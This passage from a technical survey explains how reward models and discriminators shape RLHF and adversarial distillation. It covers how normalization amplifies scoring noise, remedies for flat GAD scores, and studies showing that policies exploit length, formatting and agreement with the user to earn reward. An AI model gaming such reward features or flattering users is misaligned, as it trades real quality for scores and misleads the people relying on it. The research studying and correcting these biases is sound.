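However, normalization enlarges errors as much as real differences. Suppose each score includes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the true rewards are 0.1 and 0.2, the judge almost never ranks them in the wrong order. If they are 0.001 and 0.002, it ranks them wrongly about 24% of the time, and each mistake produces a full-size update in the wrong direction. Without normalization, the mistakes would be just as common, but the updates would be tiny.

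Multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same drawback. When Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments for their 2025 paper, it didn't change the pattern of results. They suggest that sampling more answers per prompt might help by making the gradient estimates less noisy.

### Flat scores in adversarial distillation

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in GAD, where a discriminator learns to score a teacher's answers above a student's. The student learns from differences between its own answers, but the discriminator isn't directly trained to tell those answers apart.

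The loss can even be lower when the student answers get equal scores. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0. The average Bradley–Terry loss is 0.13. If the student answers score −1 and 1 instead, their mean is unchanged but the loss rises to 0.18. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given mean student score, the loss is lowest when all the student scores are equal. But a good discriminator should still give higher scores to answers that the teacher writes relatively more often, so training doesn't have to make the scores completely equal. By contrast, an RLHF reward model trained on pairs of answers from the same policy has to separate those answers to lower its loss.

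Cui and colleagues recorded the scores throughout 1,500 steps of GAD training with a 3-billion-parameter student. Each prompt had a group of eight answers. They called a group's spread low if the standard deviation of its scores was less than 15% of the standard deviation of all scores at that step. About 8.5% of groups had low spread in the early, middle and late parts of training, so the problem wasn't limited to the start.

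Their remedy has two parts. The first adds a term to the discriminator's loss that pulls the eight sorted scores toward the spacing expected from a bell curve, about ±0.16, ±0.49, ±0.89 and ±1.53 from their mean. The second standardizes the scores and raises them to the power of 1.5, keeping their signs, before GRPO calculates the advantages. A score of 2 becomes 2.8 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.35, so clear differences count for more than near-ties.

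With both parts, at most 1.9% of groups had low spread in any third of training. Each of those groups contained eight identical answers, which no judge could tell apart. In the same run, the top-ranked answer stayed the same in 94% of groups when 5% noise was added to the advantages, compared with 87% for ordinary GAD.

The student's average grade from a language model judge rose from 48.4 to 50.2 on prompts from the training source. But the first part alone lowered the grade to 47.5 after one pass of adversarial training, and it helped only after a second pass. So spreading the scores further apart doesn't always improve the signal. The added loss term separates scores even when the answers are equally good, which could create false differences, although the final grades suggest the benefits outweighed this harm.

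Sampling more answers helped less. When Cui and colleagues doubled the number of answers per prompt for a 1-billion-parameter student, the share of low-spread groups under ordinary GAD fell only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

### How much of RLHF's gain was length?

A reward model can give the policy's answers clearly different scores and still measure little besides a shallow feature, such as length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the role of length in *A Long Way to Go* by training 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences.

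They grouped the answers by length, so that answers in the same group differed by at most 20 tokens, and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. Any improvement in reward within a group must come mostly from something other than length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
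| Win rate over supervised model, PPO with reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over supervised model, PPO with length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers before and after PPO had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was still only 15%.

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. This did about as well as the learned reward model. Language models simulated the human judges here, and may have been biased toward long answers. But such a bias can't explain the whole result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the supervised model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

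The length reward also worked less well without a KL penalty, winning 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write longer answers. Longer answers can include more useful detail, so some of this gain was worthwhile.

The longer answer won only 56% of WebGPT comparisons, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most of the training pairs. The models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

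Balancing the data so that long and short answers won equally often had mixed results. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between length and reward but left the reward model only 53% accurate. On RLCD, the correlation hardly fell. On Stack, the policy trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers than the supervised model, and its answers beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time.

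These results don't apply equally to all RLHF. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization study, length explained only about a third of the largest RLHF model's lead.

### Do current reward models have the same biases?

Newer reward models depend on answer length in more varied ways. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a standard benchmark. For school math problems, it compared an incorrect answer with a short correct answer and a longer version of the correct one. A reward model without length bias should prefer each correct version to the incorrect answer equally often.

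The older reward model in the test favored long answers. Several of the newer ones instead sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had used training data meant to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. On a broader benchmark, the correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for the older model and 0.27 for the benchmark's top-ranked model. Such correlations can't separate bias from quality, since some long answers are better. *BiasReducer* (2026) provides a clearer test by using comparisons in which people prefer the shorter or less heavily formatted answer.

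Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depended weakly on whether an answer resembled a particular language model's writing, which accounted for about 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers. Bias toward answers that agreed with the user was a larger problem. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the newer reward models could otherwise judge correctly, they favored the wrong answer 24% to 58% of the time.

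Reward models can also exploit paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one such bias can lead the policy to exploit related ones.

### What happens when the policy overuses a feature?

A frozen reward model keeps rewarding a feature no matter how often the policy uses it, while a co-trained discriminator can start to penalize it. Suppose 30% of a teacher's answers are long and 10% of the policy's are. The table shows how much more reward a long answer gets than a short one as the policy changes, assuming perfect discriminators and a reward model that overrates long answers by 0.5.

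| Policy's share of long answers | Co-trained discriminator | Discriminator frozen at the start | Frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0 | 1.35 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −3.04 | 1.35 | 0.5 |

With the frozen reward model and a KL penalty weight of 0.05, the best policy would write long answers more than 99.9% of the time. GRPO adds to this effect. When the answers in a group differ only in length, its normalization turns even a small length bonus into a full-size advantage.

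Real discriminators correct overuse less reliably. For example, GAD's largest student wrote long answers, and the length of VARL's stories fluctuated. A discriminator also can't remove a habit that the teacher shares, because it only pushes the policy to show the habit as often as the teacher does.

Retraining a reward model on new human comparisons won't remove its bias toward longer answers if labelers choose longer answers because they look more thorough.
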